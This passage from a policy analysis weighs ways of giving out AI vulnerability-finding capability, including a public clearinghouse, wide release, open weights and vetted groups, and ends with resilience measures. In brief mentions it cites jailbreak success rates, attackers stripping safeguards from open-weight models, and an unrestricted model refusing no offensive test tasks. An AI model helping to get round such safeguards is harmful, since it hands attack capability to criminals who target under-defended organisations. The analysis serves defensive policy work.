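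Participation is voluntary, which limits how many duplicates Gold Eagle can catch. If two researchers find the same flaw and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it through Gold Eagle, it will receive both reports only 9% of the time. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that researchers around the world will go on scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. She also said that the Carnegie Mellon team doesn't have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size. The White House (2026) describes Gold Eagle as using existing authorities and resources.

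A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris called it a "bug jackpot" and recalled that CISA, one of the agencies involved, had left keys to its own cloud account in a public code repository for six months. She doubted that any central body could set a single patching order that would be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

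Experts disagree about whether the government should be doing this. Stamos, who supported Glasswing in April, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing a great job and that Congress had given the public role to CISA, which the government should restaff. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard had started their own schemes for coordinating fixes. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, still thought the government had an important job in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA had no place on a newer White House AI task force, so rebuilding its role looked no closer.

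### The case for wide release

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks restriction makes everyone much less safe. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he proposes making the best closed models widely available with monitoring and having American companies also release stronger open-weight models. His argument is strongest for closed models that are no better than open ones, and it weakens as closed models get further ahead.

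He first claims that a new capability helps both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on who adopts it, how, and how fast. Supporters of restriction can agree and reply that attackers adopt faster because they have no updates to test.

Saxe also says that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. That is true of Microsoft and Google. But an attacker may need only one way in, and well-staffed security teams at a thousand banks don't protect a hospital that has none. Checking new code also doesn't protect machines that nobody can update.

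He thinks skilled attackers can already get into any organisation they want, so defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. That may be roughly right for the best attack teams. But wide release could give ordinary criminals similar skills, and there are many more of them. It would also make the best-defended networks easier to attack.

He points out that the predicted crisis hadn't arrived. AI that writes convincing scam messages had been available for years without transforming crime, and threat reports up to July showed AI mostly improving existing tactics. But scam messages were already plentiful before AI, whereas writing exploits used to take experts. Developers were also withholding the models that were best at writing exploits, so we would expect a quiet few months whether the restriction had worked or the threat had been exaggerated, and the evidence doesn't show which.

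Saxe argues that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can make them more useful by removing their safeguards and training them further. He did not measure the gap, but later measurements by AISI and Epoch AI support his claim. A gap of a few months supports a short restriction as much as it supports no restriction, because a vendor that patches quickly can fix most of its flaws in that time.

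His claim that attackers won't rely heavily on monitored models is harder to accept, because the state-backed group that Anthropic caught in 2025 relied heavily on one. But if he is right about most attackers, selling a monitored model to everyone would do little to help them.

The case for American open weights rests on a different danger, which is dependence on Chinese models. Saxe imagines 80% of the AI computing in democracies running on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls and that execute commands on everyone's servers. He considers that much worse than giving attackers a better tool. The best reply is that a company can compete with Chinese models without releasing its strongest hacking model. An American model that only matched Kimi K3.1 Pro would give defenders an alternative without giving attackers much that is new.

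Saxe thinks stopping the spread of the capability would take more cooperation between the US and China than is realistic. But restriction aims only to delay the spread, and the first Glasswing members got their head start without any agreement with China.

He advises fixing neglected basics such as administrator pages open to the internet, missing multi-factor login, outdated software, staff accounts with too many permissions, and networks with no internal barriers. Supporters of restriction can accept all of this. Most of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated didn't start with an exploit, so much of this work would help no matter which models the public can use.

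Developers have since moved some way towards his position by selling Fable 5 and Astra to everyone. The remaining dispute is mostly about exploit writing and similar skills, which they still reserve for vetted users.

### Comparing the arrangements

Concentration depends on the number of AI suppliers as well as the number of approved members. In a July IMF article, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) advises against policies that implicitly favour a small set of approved AI providers or push firms to converge, because these increase common dependencies and correlated failures. He accepts that known suppliers have benefits and wants authorities to weigh them against these risks. He also recommends mapping the whole system's dependence on AI, setting minimum resilience standards for key providers, and planning for outages that hit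 many firms together.

By that standard, admitting 2,000 organisations instead of 200 changes little if all of them use the same company's model. Open weights come closest to meeting the standard, and a clearinghouse can also come close if it accepts findings from any model.

In the table, "measured" means someone has published data on the point or the event has happened. "Argued" means the entry rests on reasoning, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence or reasoning to judge.

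| Arrangement | Attackers' gain | Speed of fixing shared software | Exposure of outsiders | Worst joint failure | Dependence on one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group of large firms | Small unless access leaks (argued) | Fast at some vendors, but 12% of open-source reports fixed by November (measured) | High for their own code and networks (argued) | Larger if customers move to members (argued) | High, as newest models went offline in June (measured) |
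| Thousands of vetted defenders | Small if the developer closes leaks quickly (argued) | Unknown | Lower, though some fail vetting (argued) | Unknown | High (argued) |
| General release with safeguards | 8.5% of jailbreak requests to Astra succeeded (measured) | Unknown | Low for finding flaws, higher for confirming them (argued) | Unknown | High, as Fable 5 was offline for 19 days (measured) |
| Open weights | Full and permanent, as Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks (measured) | Unknown | Low for those with chips and staff (argued) | Larger if many attackers get a much better tool at once (argued) | Low (argued) |
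| Scanning service | Small, mainly lists of flaws (argued) | Unknown | Low for firms that write software (argued) | Unknown | High (argued) |
| Public clearinghouse | Small unless thieves take its store of flaws (argued) | Unknown | Lower where warnings arrive (argued) | One theft could expose many programs (argued) | Low if it takes findings from any model (argued) |

The largest gap is in how quickly flaws get fixed, and faster fixing is the main reason for giving anyone the capability early. Moussouris advises anyone starting a new scheme to record how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often bugs return, before and after it starts. Without the earlier figures, nobody will know whether the scheme helped.

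The worst joint failures are also hard to compare. Restriction could draw every firm onto one hardened platform, while open weights could give attackers a tool that breaks many platforms in the same year. In the earlier loss model, these failures caused 5,000 and 5,600 units of harm respectively, but the model's inputs were invented, and small changes to them would reverse the order.

### Measures that help under any arrangement

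Staged updates limit the harm from a bad patch, whichever model found the flaw. Suppose a vendor sends each update to 1% of its customers, then to 10%, then to everyone, and each of the two early stages has an 80% chance of revealing a fault. A bad update would stop at 1% of customers 80% of the time, stop at 10% of them 16% of the time, and reach everyone 4% of the time. If harm grows with the square of the number of customers hit, the average harm is about 1/24 of what it would be if the vendor updated everyone at once.

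Who is in each stage matters, because a bad patch could still stop a country's payments if the vendor put all of that country's banks in the 1% group. A clearing house should also update its main and backup systems at different stages, or one bad patch could stop both.

A second model from another supplier protects against outages and, less reliably, against shared blind spots. Running it on a small part of the code would show a firm how much its main model misses and keep staff in practice for a sudden switch. Current subsidies push small organisations towards relying on one supplier. OpenAI has committed $1 billion over six months to help organisations such as water utilities, grid operators and small banks use its models, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the money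 is credits, access and training rather than cash. A utility can't spend OpenAI credits on a competitor's model or an engineer, but it could spend a public cash grant on either.

Firms can also limit how far a breach spreads. Suppose an intruder who gets into one machine on an open network can reach all 1,000 others. If the owner divides the network into sections of 50 and an intruder has a 10% chance of getting from one section into the rest of the network, the average break-in reaches about 145 machines. The barriers help whether the intruder used a stolen password, a leaked list or a flaw that every model missed. Gold Eagle could limit a breach of its own store in the same way by encrypting the records of each vendor's flaws under a separate key.

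Paid help for maintainers deals with the slowest part of the process. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers (2024)* notes that some maintainers have burned out or left their projects. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* figures, its researchers and outside engineers had found 858 possible flaws in 41 open-source projects and written 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143, or more than half. The accepted patches equal about 17% of the findings, compared with 12% of the reports in Anthropic's record, although the two companies count different things. The share of patches accepted suggests that writing fixes is worth paying for.

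Anthropic's new fund for open-source security is worth $35 million, again in credits. The same sum in cash would pay 175 engineers $200,000 each for a year, about one engineer for every four projects in its record. Moussouris wants governments to fund maintainers and to consider making commercial vendors liable for flaws. She would also require closed-source companies to spend a percentage of their profits on the open-source libraries they use. This levy would take the most from the richest vendors, whereas Stamp worried in 2004 that liability would favour them.
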